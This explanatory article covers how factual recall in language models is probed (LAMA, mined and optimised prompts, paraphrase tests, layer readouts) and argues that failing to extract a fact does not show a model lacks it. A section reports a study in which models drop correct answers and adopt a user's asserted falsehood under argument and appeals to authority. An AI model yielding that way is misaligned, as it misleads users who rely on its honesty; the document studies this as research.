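# Why Failing to Extract a Fact Does Not Prove a Language Model Lacks It

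## How factual recall is measured and why the result is a lower bound

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Much of that text states facts, so the model can often complete "The capital of France is" correctly without looking anything up. Researchers call this ability factual recall and measure it by giving the model many prompts with known answers and counting the correct completions.

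A model that gets a fact wrong under one phrasing of a question may get it right under another, so researchers have long described scores on factual recall tests as a lower bound on the share of the tested facts that the model knows. This claim is easy to prove if two conditions hold, but it is harder to establish whether they hold in a given test. Researchers also disagree about what it takes for a model to know something.

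### From a triple to a probability

Tests of factual recall usually draw on a database such as Wikidata, which stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Dante, place of birth, Florence). For each relation, the experimenter writes a template, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then fills in the subject and leaves the object blank. The result, "Dante was born in ___", is called a cloze prompt. The database's object, Florence, is the gold answer.

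The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Current large language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two operations in each layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so in the prompt "New Orleans is in", the vector for "in" can take up information from "New" and "Orleans". A small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state.

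In a model that reads from left to right, the prediction of the next word comes from a single hidden state, the one for the last token after the last layer. Whatever the earlier layers have worked out about New Orleans must reach that vector to affect the answer. The final step multiplies the hidden state h by a learned matrix W and adds an offset b, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

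p = softmax(W h + b)

The probabilities must sum to one, so a higher probability for one word leaves less for the others. A correct answer can lose first place because another word's score went up, even if its own score stayed the same.

### One fact through the LAMA benchmark

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which became a model for later tests. LAMA's largest part, T-REx, has about 34,000 Wikidata triples in 41 relations, with one hand-written template for each relation. BERT, a transformer that reads the words on both sides of a blank, performed best. The experimenter puts a mask token in the blank, and BERT's last hidden state at that token gives the prediction. LAMA uses only single-token objects, and every model ranks the same 21,000 or so tokens, because a larger vocabulary would otherwise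 make the task harder.

One of the facts is that the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence. The prompt is "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in" followed by the mask. The larger version of BERT ranked Rome first and Florence second. Both had a log probability of −1.8 after rounding, or about one chance in six if the logarithms are natural, and Naples followed at −1.9. LAMA's main score, precision at one, gives a fact 1 if the gold answer ranks first and 0 otherwise. Conti's birthplace therefore scored 0, the same as if Florence had ranked last of the 21,000 candidate words.

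Other scores of zero are even weaker evidence that the model lacks a fact. When asked what an English bulldog is a subclass of, the model ranked "dogs" first and the expected answer, "dog", third, so it scored zero.

Averaged over the relations, BERT-large scored 32.3% on T-REx. It scored much higher on one-to-one relations such as capital cities (74.5%) than on relations where both sides can have several partners (24.3%). The BERT models ranked the correct answer among their top ten candidates in around 60% of cases and among their top hundred in 80%. A score such as 32.3% therefore depends on the whole extraction method, which includes the prompt, the readout position (the token and layer whose hidden state supplies the answer) and the rule for what counts as success.

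### Where the lower-bound reading comes from

Petroni and colleagues pointed out the first of these choices themselves. For some relations, they had found templates that worked better than the ones they used, and others that worked worse. They concluded that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows, and they defended using one template per relation by comparing the model to an ordinary database. A database that files employment under "works-for" returns nothing to a user who asks for "is-working-for", even though it contains employment records.

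In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) started from the premise that these tests give only a lower bound on what a model knows, because the model may have learned a fact from a sentence built quite differently from the experimenter's template. For example, an experimenter may ask where Barack Obama "was born" when the model learned the fact from "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii."

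One example is DirectX, a Microsoft software product. Given "DirectX is developed by", BERT ranked Intel first, with a log probability of −1.06, and Microsoft second, with −2.21. Given "DirectX is created by", it ranked Microsoft first. Microsoft's log probability had barely changed, at −2.23, but Intel's had dropped to −2.30. When only the top-ranked answer counts, this drop turns a failure into a success.

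Recent work still treats measured recall as a lower bound. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a web tool that works without a fixed list of questions, because the paper argues that a benchmark can reveal only the knowledge somebody thought to ask about. The tool asks a model for triples about one starting entity, then for triples about the entities named in those, and so on. Its largest run started from Berlin and produced 223,237 triples about Germany in 6.3 days. The paper still calls the output a lower bound, because the prompt affects what the model returns. In the paper's demonstration, Gemma 4 26B yielded 63,900 facts about San Francisco when the tool ran in Spanish and 51,200 when it ran in English.

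### The bound and its proof

Take a set of n tested facts, and let K be the subset that the model knows. Each extraction method m recovers some subset R(m). Now apply several methods and count a fact as recovered when at least one of them succeeds. Measured recall is then the size of the union divided by n:

r = |R(m₁) ∪ R(m₂) ∪ … ∪ R(mₖ)| / n

Another method can add facts to the union but never remove one, so r cannot fall as the list of methods grows. If one prompt recovers 30 facts out of 100 and another recovers 25, with 18 in common, the two together recover 37. Jiang and colleagues report this kind of count as their "oracle" score, which reached 52.6% for the smaller BERT, compared with 31.1% for the hand-written prompts alone. The score can fall if an experimenter instead averages the predictions of several prompts, because an additional bad prompt can push a correct answer out of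 first place.

So far K has played no part. To connect r with what the model knows, one needs the premise that every recovered fact is a known fact, or R(m) ⊆ K for every method. The union then lies inside K as well, and r ≤ |K| / n. That is the lower bound. If the premise fails, the exact relation is:

measured recall = true share − share missed + share wrongly credited

The inequality is guaranteed to hold only if the last term is zero. The argument doesn't limit the middle term, which is why failure is such weak evidence that the model lacks a fact. Inferring absence from failure requires the opposite inclusion, K ⊆ R(m₁) ∪ … ∪ R(mₖ), meaning that the methods together miss nothing in K.

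The difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the difference between the true values, so a drop in measured recall does not show that a model has lost knowledge. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that a model's score on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, dropped from 65.0 to 44.0 after further training on a specialised subject. The paper interprets the drop as a failure to produce answers, not as erasure. It is right not to call the drop erasure, because the model may still know as many of the answers as before but produce fewer of them. As evidence, the paper reports that scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly, but those tests cover other facts, so they cannot show that the particular trivia answers survived.

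### Lucky guesses

The first way to credit a model wrongly is to count a correct guess as knowledge. Some LAMA prompts make guessing easy. The prompt "London Jazz Festival is located in" contains its own answer, and a model can complete "The original language of Mon oncle Benjamin is" with "French" just by recognising the language of the title. Researchers later removed such easy cases to make a harder subset called LAMA-UHN, and Jiang and colleagues found that scores fell dramatically on it. Guessing is also easier when some answers are much more common than others. More than half of the gold answers for "native language" in the T-REx data are French, and a procedure that ignores the subject and names the most common object for each relation scores 22.0% overall.

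Counting a fact as known if any of several prompts retrieves it makes lucky guesses more likely to count as knowledge. Suppose a model does not know a fact and each prompt has an independent chance g of producing the gold answer. With k prompts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ. For g = 2% and 40 prompts, the number of candidates that Jiang and colleagues generated with each of their methods, this comes to 55%. Real prompts tend to repeat one another's wrong guesses, so the true inflation must be smaller. Adding prompts therefore tightens the lower bound by finding missed facts, but it also weakens the assumption behind the bound, that a correct answer shows the model knows the fact.

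Requiring the model to be confident helps somewhat to exclude lucky guesses, but it also misses more facts that the model has. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts a success only when the model gives the correct answer a probability above a threshold, which is itself greater than one half. Florence, at one chance in six, would fail this test, and so would many facts that a model ranks first without much confidence.

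### Methods that supply the answer

The second way a test can wrongly credit a model with a fact is by supplying the fact in the prompt. The prompt "Conti was born in Florence. Conti was born in" does this openly, but prompts found by automatic search can do it less visibly. Some search methods adjust the prompt, token by token or number by number, until it produces correct answers on a set of training facts. *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of the field by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), cites experiments in which such prompts "retrieved" facts from models whose parameters were still random. Those models had learned nothing, so the information behind the correct answers came from the prompts, most likely as statistics about which objects are common for each relation.

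Yin and colleagues search for prompts by starting from an ordinary question and altering it to raise the probability of a given answer, with a penalty for drifting from the original meaning. Because the search uses the answer, the resulting prompt might leak it, so they also ran the search on false facts as a control. With the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA2, the searched prompts elicited 71.4% of true facts in one collection and 3.4% of the answers in a collection of counterfactual ones. Ordinary paraphrases, counting a success on any of them, elicited 54.8% of the true facts and 3.3% of the counterfactual answers.

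The same control showed that asking LLaMA2 whether complete statements were correct was a much worse method. The model accepted 44.2% of the true statements under at least one paraphrase, but also 36.5% of the counterfactual ones, so most of its apparent knowledge was a tendency to say yes.

If prompts fail to elicit false facts, this control is good evidence against crude leakage but weaker evidence against subtler leakage. A false answer often contradicts what the model has learned, which makes it hard to elicit. But a true answer that the model does not know may be typical for its relation, so a slight push from the prompt could be enough to produce it.

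Some methods deliberately supply part of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, start the model's reply with the first token of the gold answer and let it continue. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with answers of at least two tokens. Their main results exclude one-token answers because the cue would have been the whole answer. They state that correction by the cue alone does not show that the model encodes the fact, and they call such errors "cue-recoverable" until other tests have confirmed more. The cue narrows the possible answers, sometimes to one plausible name, so facts recovered this way cannot count toward a lower bound without further evidence.

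Giordano and colleagues have a related problem because their tool has no gold answers to check against. One of its triples places the two wings of the Transamerica Pyramid, a San Francisco skyscraper, near the base, when they are at the top. They acknowledge that the tool collects false beliefs as well as true ones. The number of triples is a lower bound on what a model will assert, but someone would have to verify them before the count could be a lower bound on what the model knows.

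### What it means to know a fact

The proof left K undefined, and what a failure can show depends on how we define it. Yin and colleagues sort knowledge into three classes: prompt-agnostic, which the model gives correctly under every wording of the question; prompt-sensitive, which it gives correctly under only some wordings; and unanswerable, which it gives correctly under none. Under a lenient definition, the model knows everything in the first two classes, while under a strict one it knows only what is in the first.

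Under the lenient view a single failure eliminates one wording out of an unlimited number. Under the strict view a single failure settles the matter, provided that it is reliable: the wording must really ask for the same fact, the result must repeat, and the scoring must be right. (The English bulldog would not qualify.)

Whether a score is a lower or an upper bound also depends on the definition of knowledge. In the lenient sense, a model knows a fact if it answers correctly under at least one wording. In the strict sense, it must answer correctly under all of them. Guesses and leaks aside, the score under a single wording is a lower bound on lenient knowledge, because other wordings may elicit more facts. It is also an upper bound on strict knowledge, because the model may miss some of the same facts when they are worded differently. Testing more wordings can therefore raise the lenient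 count and lower the strict one. Researchers who say that prompts give a lower bound are assuming the lenient definition.

Researchers can test only a sample of the possible wordings of a question. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, accounts for this by defining two boundaries. A fact lies within the "parametric" boundary if at least one of all possible expressions works, and within the "outward" boundary if all the expressions actually tested work. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report how often 13 models answered factual and mathematical questions correctly under at least one paraphrase and under all of them. In up to 47% of the sets of equivalent questions, a model's answers fell into conflicting categories, such as correct and incorrect. They describe the share correct under at least one paraphrase as an approximate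 upper limit on latent knowledge, but it is still a lower bound on what some wording would bring out, since the wording that works may not be among those tested.

Herrmann and Levinstein give a reasonable argument for the strict view. They hold that a model's internal state counts as a belief only if, among other things, it stays the same when a sentence is rephrased. If a measurement shows that a model accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog" but rejects "the dog is to the left of the cup", it is unclear what the model believes about the cup. They treat this coherence as a matter of degree, as it is in people, so a model can fail occasionally and still have beliefs. The strict view also suits anyone who has to rely on the answers, because users phrase the same question in different ways.

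The way people talk about each other's knowledge supports the lenient view. Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue cannot produce it, but may recall it a moment later when asked in a different way. Few would say that the person did not know the name. The strict view, taken literally, would also imply that models know very little, because failing on one obscure phrasing among thousands would be enough to disqualify a fact.

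The lenient view also has a weakness. If knowing a fact only means answering correctly under some wording, a lucky guess counts as knowledge and the lower bound is true by definition. Philosophers have mostly wanted to exclude guesses, and *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) sets out five definitions of knowledge that they have proposed. The paper also surveys 105 people on these definitions, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists.

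| A model knows p if… | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| p is true and the model believes it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| the belief is also justified | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| p is in the model's store of knowledge, with no further analysis | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| the true belief results from aiming at the truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| believing p leads to correct predictions | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

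LAMA-style tests come closest to the first definition, and Fierro and colleagues note that a model needs to succeed on only one wording to pass them. The survey question simplified that definition. The full philosophical version also requires the model to believe whatever follows from p and nothing that contradicts p.

The worked example is "Platypuses are mammals". Llama-3-8B answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model does not know the fact under the full version of the first definition, although it answered the direct question correctly. It does know the fact under the second definition, because it could give a sound step-by-step justification, and under the fifth, because the rule about eggs holds for most mammals. Two of these verdicts depend on questions that a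 recall test would not include.

Respondents also split on the general question of whether language models know anything at present. Among philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while among computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes.

In practice, experimenters tend to settle on a rule for when to count a failure. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tests whether small models understand 111 alternative names for household objects. It records a persistent failure only when a model is wrong under five different question formats, and then treats those failures as gaps in the model's knowledge. Five failures are better evidence than one, but the rule implicitly adopts the lenient definition, under which one correct answer is enough, and a sixth format could still produce one.

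The disagreement matters less when the claim is that a fact is missing altogether. Suppose a model fails under one wording and succeeds under another, with guessing and leakage excluded. A strict reader will say that the model does not know the fact, but must accept that the fact is somewhere in the model, since the second answer came from there. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) classifies each fact as encoded or not and, separately, as known or not. On the strict view, one failure can refute the claim that the model knows a fact, but it does not show that the model lacks the fact.

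## Experiments with prompt wording

If a model gives a fact in response to one wording but not another, better prompts should raise measured recall. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups tested this on BERT and raised its LAMA score from 31% to almost 49% without changing the model. However, much of the gain came from answers that had been built into the prompts during the search for better ones. More recent studies examine how much the wording of a question, and the text before it, still affects which facts current models return.

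### Mined and paraphrased prompts

Jiang and colleagues wanted many prompts for each of LAMA's 41 relations without writing them by hand. In their first method, they took pairs of subjects and objects that stand in the relation and searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both. They used the words between the two names as the prompt, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields "[S] was born in [O]". This doesn't work for "The capital of France is Paris", because the word that identifies the relation comes before both names. For such sentences they used a parser, a program that links each word to the words it depends on grammatically. They took the stretch of text covered by the shortest chain of links between the two names, which gives "capital of [S] is [O]".

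The second method paraphrases an existing prompt by machine-translating it into German and back. It produces seven German versions, translates each into seven English versions, and ranks the 49 candidates by the probability the translation models assign to the round trip. For example, it can turn "[S] shares a border with [O]" into "[S] adjoins [O]".

To choose among the candidates, they collected about 950 further Wikidata facts per relation, none of them in the LAMA test. The simplest choice is the single prompt that gets the most of these training facts right. Another is to combine several prompts by averaging their log probabilities. For a subject x, a candidate answer y and prompts t₁ to t_K, the score is:

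s(y) = (1/K) × [log P(y | x, t₁) + … + log P(y | x, t_K)]

The softmax function then turns the scores back into probabilities. Averaging logarithms penalises any answer that even one prompt makes very unlikely.

In the DirectX example, "developed by" favours Intel so strongly that averaging it with "created by" still leaves Intel ahead of Microsoft, the correct answer, by −1.68 to −2.22. A third prompt, "___ released the DirectX", was mined from Wikipedia and puts the blank first. With this prompt, Microsoft scores −1.77 and Intel falls outside the top five, so its score is −3.19 or lower. Averaged over all three prompts, Microsoft leads with −2.07 to Intel's −2.18 at best.

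Jiang and colleagues also tried a weighted version, which gives each prompt its own weight instead of 1/K and sets the weights to maximize the probability of the gold answers to the training facts.

With BERT-base (110 million parameters), the hand-written prompts recovered 31.1% of the facts, the best single prompt for each relation 34.1%, and the weighted ensemble 39.6%. The oracle score, which counts a fact as recovered if any prompt succeeds, was 52.6%, but this rule can't be used to look up an unknown fact because it requires knowing which prompt was right. BERT-large scored 32.3%, 39.4%, 43.9% and 56.1% on the same four measures.

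Some of the largest gains came from changing a single word in the prompt. Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in the prompt for a sports player's position raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 points. For country of origin, changing "was created in" to "was made in" raised accuracy by 10.8 points, and changing it to "is created in" raised it by 10.0. Jiang and colleagues concluded that language models were still brittle to small changes in how people query them.

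They also reported a stricter score, which computes accuracy separately for each distinct answer within a relation and then averages the results, so a model gets little credit for naming the most common answer every time. On this measure, BERT-base scored 22.8% with both the hand-written prompts and the best single prompts. The weighted ensemble reached 26.6%, a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 8.5 points on the ordinary score. Much of the improvement on the ordinary score therefore seems to have come from common answers.

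### Prompts found by gradient search

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) dropped the requirement that a prompt be readable English. Its prompts consist of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens, and the mask. A search program picks the triggers, which are the same for every subject in a relation.

The search begins with masks in all the trigger positions and replaces one at a time. Running the model on every possible replacement would take too long, so the program estimates the benefit of each from a gradient. The gradient gives the direction in which a change to a token's input vector, called its embedding, would most increase the log probability of the gold answer. For a token w with embedding e(w), the estimate is:

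benefit of w ≈ e(w) · ∇ log P(gold answer | prompt)

The program takes the tokens with the highest estimates, runs the model with each one in the prompt, and keeps the one that makes the gold answers most probable. It repeats this process over many batches of training facts.

This raised BERT-base's score to 43.3%, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts. The resulting prompts are mostly gibberish. The one for the genre that the pianist Hall Overton played is "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto", followed by the mask. Shin and colleagues took the score as evidence that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested. They had barred proper nouns and the gold answers of the training facts from the triggers, to stop the search from writing common answers into the prompt. Even so, they acknowledged that when one answer dominates the training facts,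 the prompts often just make that answer more likely.

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) removed the last restriction, that a trigger must be a real token. BERT-base takes in each token as a vector of 768 numbers, and the paper's method, OptiPrompt, can put any 768 numbers in a trigger position. With five positions, it has 3,840 numbers to adjust for each relation. OptiPrompt keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts these numbers by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the average −log P(gold answer) over 800 training facts.

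The best version of OptiPrompt, which starts from the embeddings of the words in the hand-written prompt, scored 48.6%. AutoPrompt's published prompts scored 42.2% on the same test. The hand-written prompts still scored highest on the two relations about capital cities, with 68.0% against OptiPrompt's 59.6% and AutoPrompt's 58.0%, so optimised prompts can miss facts that an ordinary sentence recovers.

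### Whether the prompts learned the answers

A score of 48.6% raises the lower bound on what the model knows only if the prompts don't supply answers themselves. Zhong and colleagues found that prompts can supply answers even when the training and test facts are different. Researchers had assumed they couldn't, since learning that Dante was born in Florence should reveal nothing about where John Donne was born.

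They first predicted the LAMA answers from the training facts without any language model. Always giving the most common answer for the relation scored 17.3%. A Naive Bayes classifier, which also uses how often each answer occurs with each word in the subject's name, scored 24.6%. It scored 59.6% on the relation "member of", apparently because it had learned that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. It scored 62.0% on "manufacturer", because a product's name often includes its maker's, as with the Chevrolet Impala.

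They then checked whether prompts could pick up the same regularities by running the prompt searches on a copy of BERT with random parameters, a control similar to those used for trained probes. On a slightly reduced test set, OptiPrompt got 19.9% of the facts right with the random model, compared with 50.8% with the real one. Nearly all of the random model's correct answers came from giving a relation's most common answer every time.

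AutoPrompt's score of 0% on the random model does not show that it learns nothing from its training data. Searching for prompts is harder when the model is random, so the control can understate what a search learns with a real model. For six relations, AutoPrompt found prompts that made the real BERT give the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. Its prompt for "position held" made BERT answer "bishop" for every subject in the test.

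Choosing among ordinary sentences can also have this effect. The hand-written prompt for the same relation is "[S] has the position of", and the prompt from Jiang and colleagues' collection, LPAQA, only adds the word "a" at the end. BERT predicted "bishop" 9.5% of the time with the first prompt and 50.9% with the second, although only 27.3% of the gold answers are "bishop". Accuracy on the relation rose from 8.0% to 16.1%. This result came from selecting the wording that did best on the training facts, without optimising any numbers.

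### How much of the gain survives

Zhong and colleagues separated the two sources of success by dividing the test facts into easy and hard. A fact was easy if at least one of three predictors got it right after learning from the training facts, and hard otherwise. One predictor was the Naive Bayes classifier. The other two were copies of BERT trained directly on the facts, one after all its parameters were randomised and the other after only its token embeddings were.

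| Facts recovered from BERT-base | Hand-written prompts | LPAQA, best single prompt | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard facts (23,493) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Easy facts (10,546) | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| All facts (34,039) | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

On the hard facts, AutoPrompt's advantage over the hand-written prompts shrinks from 11.1 points to 2.4, and LPAQA's from 3.0 to 1.3. OptiPrompt keeps 8.7 of its 17.5 points. Since hard facts make up 69% of the test, they account for roughly a third of OptiPrompt's overall gain and about 15% of AutoPrompt's. (These shares are approximate because the scores are averages over relations of different sizes.)

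The results vary widely between relations. The 23.2-point gain from "plays at" almost disappears on the hard facts, where accuracy rose only from 0.0% to 0.2%, compared with a rise from 1.3% to 56.7% on the easy ones. The easy facts make up 41.7% of this relation, and answering "midfielder" every time would also score 41.7%. The new wording apparently led BERT to output a position, nearly always midfielder, so the gain is not evidence that BERT had stored any particular player's position.

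Citizenship gives stronger evidence that rewording helps. LAMA's template, "[S] is ___ citizen", is barely grammatical, and BERT got none of the facts right with it. With "[S] is a citizen of", it scored 41.5% overall and 31.9% on the hard facts. For religion, a new prompt raised accuracy on the hard facts from 1.4% to 35.6%. In both cases the template caused the zero or near-zero score, so it would have been a serious mistake to treat that score as proof that the model lacked the facts.

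The split between easy and hard facts is only a rough guide to what BERT knew. Zhong and colleagues point out that some hard facts may be predictable from the training data in ways their three predictors missed. BERT may also know many of the easy facts, since a model can learn a fact that is also easy to guess. Even the hand-written prompts, which involved no training facts, did better on the easy set. So 33.0% isn't a clean lower bound on how many of the hard facts BERT knew, and it would be wrong to discard all of the successes on the easy ones.

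A different test suggests that the optimised prompts were tuned to one direction of questioning. In *The Queen of England is not England's Queen*, Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) asked BERT for an object, then put its answer into the prompt and asked for the subject. The test measures coherence, not truth, so BERT passed if it gave Berlin as the capital of Malta and then Malta as the country whose capital is Berlin. Averaged over this order and the reverse, BERT-base passed 10.8% of the time with hand-written prompts and 7.2% with AutoPrompt's. When the test asked for the object first, the rate was 9.7% with hand-written prompts and 1.5% with AutoPrompt's. Youssef and colleagues suggest that AutoPrompt's prompts had overfitted the distribution of objects. Because AutoPrompt's search had rewarded only the prediction of objects, the lower rate does not show that the objects it recovered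 were guesses, but it does weaken the case for reading a higher LAMA score as better access to stored facts.

### Paraphrases and current models

BERT only fills in blanks, but developers train current models to follow instructions in many formats, so wording might matter less to them. Faghih and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing questions. They discarded any paraphrase that shared at least 80% of its words with the original question or failed either of two automatic tests of meaning. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and judged that the two questions had exactly the same meaning in 92–98% of them, depending on the dataset. The models answered without random sampling, so any change in an answer had to come from the wording.

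Rewording the questions changed average accuracy very little, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wordings and 37.4% averaged over all the wordings. GPT-3.5 went from 9.1% to 7.1%. But for 21.8% of questions, the verdict on GPT-3.5's original answer differed from the most common verdict across the paraphrases, and 39.8% of the sets of paraphrases received more than one verdict.

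Those percentages overstate how often a known fact disappears, because graders marked answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a switch between the last two also counts as a change. GPT-3.5 answered so few questions correctly that such switches must make up at least a quarter of the 21.8%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a similar amount of instability on other benchmarks. On average, models gave the same answer to every paraphrase for about 70–85% of questions and two to four different answers for the rest.

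In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored it by the probabilities of the answer options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was half a point when a second language model judged the written answers.

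They also asked people to grade GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 SimpleQA questions under all 12 templates. For 88% of the questions, the verdict never changed, but this includes any questions that the model got wrong every time. Faghih and colleagues measured the same model's accuracy on SimpleQA at 15.7%. At that rate it would get about eight of the 50 questions right, and the template changed the verdict on six. The 88% figure is therefore compatible with wording having a large effect on the facts that the model can produce at all.

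The two groups also varied different parts of the prompt. Hua and colleagues changed only the instructions and the answer format, while Faghih and colleagues rewrote the question. However, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found models insensitive to question phrasing in its own tests. The safest reading is that rewording changes a current model's total score by a few points at most, but can still determine whether it gets a particular fact right. A stable average is therefore weak evidence about whether a model lacks a particular fact.

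### What comes before the question

Text before the question can also hide a fact, and more thoroughly than awkward phrasing can. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. Without the false statement, every model they tested with at least 1.4 billion parameters could name at least 85% of the capitals, so a wrong answer after the false statement usually concealed a fact that the model could produce.

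When the prompt contained a false statement, how often a model kept to its memorised answer depended heavily on the form of the question. For Qwen3-14B, the rate differed by 95 percentage points between a question-and-answer layout and "Of course, the capital of Poland is". With 128 tokens of irrelevant text about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B followed the false statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same text made some models from other families follow it less often, by as much as 39 points.

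When the prompt contained no false statement, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author for 0% of the test books. Fouilhé and colleagues attribute this to the models not having stored the facts, which may well be true of such small models. But the evidence is a score from a single template, and BERT also scored zero on citizenship until someone fixed the wording of the prompt.

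Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested whether models keep giving a correct answer when a user argues with them. They included a fact only if the model answered correctly under two wordings, which makes a lucky guess less likely. A simulated user then contradicted the model, asserted a specific wrong answer, insisted on it and finally appealed to an authority. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly under both wordings on 313 of 1,500 questions, then adopted the wrong answer on 300 of those 313.

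A conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, so the pressure cannot have erased anything. What it changed was the input from which the model had to answer. To measure the effect, Dutta and colleagues saved conversations at the point where the model gave in, edited the history in different ways, and asked the same final question each time. In 46 such cases Llama 3.2 3B gave:

- 16 correct answers with the full argument still in the conversation;
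- 32 when only the original question and its own correct answer remained;
- 42 when the question remained but a neutral acknowledgement replaced the answer;
- 41 with no history at all.

The difference between 16 and 42 is far too large to be due to chance. The same comparison for the Qwen and DeepSeek models did not remain significant after correction for multiple tests, so the size of the effect may be specific to Llama. The size of the effect also depends on details of the setup. An earlier run of the full-history condition, with slightly different execution settings, produced 7 correct answers out of 46.

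Rewording the final question helped much less than removing the conversation history. In a separate set of 47 cases of ordinary user disagreement, Llama gave 24 correct answers with the original wording and 29 with a new one, not a significant difference. Removing the history gave 39. Rewording the user's contradiction mattered more than rewording the question. Two of the researchers independently wrote twelve new contradictions, and Llama gave in to these 22 percentage points less often on average than to the standard one. Qwen 3.5 4B gave in 27 points more often when the pressure was spread over several turns than when it all came in the last one.

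Models that failed to recover had not always accepted the falsehood. In an earlier run with 126 cases across five models, models given the full history answered correctly 68 times, endorsed the wrong answer 20 times, and refused or hedged 36 times. A test that records only "correct" or "not correct" would not separate the refusals and hedges from the false answers, or either of them from cases where the model never had the fact.

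### The last words before the answer

A controlled experiment partly explains why some changes of wording matter so much more than others. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained small models on invented facts, all written as plain statements such as "The capital of X is Y", and then asked for them in other forms. When the prompt was a list entry ending in a colon, "- Capital of X:", a model gave the correct capital only 0.2% of the time. Changing the ending to "is" raised accuracy to 81.4%.

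Across sixteen forms of request, accuracy depended on how many of the training sentence's final words came just before the answer. It was 2% with one matching word, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text at the start of the prompt did not change which forms worked. The plant-cell text in Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment did make a difference, but it stood between a false statement and the question, where it could affect how strongly the model relied on the statement.

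Training can remove most of this sensitivity. A second model, which had earlier been trained on other facts in five different forms, recovered 97.7% of the new capitals from the list entry. Current models are trained on questions in a huge variety of forms, which may be why rewording has a fairly small average effect on them. In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) argue from a theoretical analysis that the prompt can in turn outweigh the choice of fine-tuning data in determining which facts a model gives back.

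The final words probably matter because they strongly influence the last token's hidden state, which produces the prediction. When Jang and colleagues kept the list entry but replaced only this hidden state with the one from the statement form, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%.

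## Where in the network the answer is read

The prompt experiments all read the answer from the end of the last layer, where the model itself produces it. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 280 hidden states in which an experimenter could look for a fact. Reading from a different hidden state can recover answers that never reach the output, but it can also miss answers that the model gives readily. An experimenter who relied on that state alone would count known facts as missing.

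### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-J and a 48-layer version of GPT-2 complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. Attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens, so they blocked parts of it and measured the effect on the answer. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In earlier layers, blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45%.

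The relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject does. Researchers examined that information by applying the model's final step, which turns a vector into a ranking of words, to the hidden state of the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top words included Marvel, Avenger and Stark. In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a subject also occurred in Wikipedia passages about it. Most of these attributes came from the small neural networks in the early layers. Switching off these networks cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

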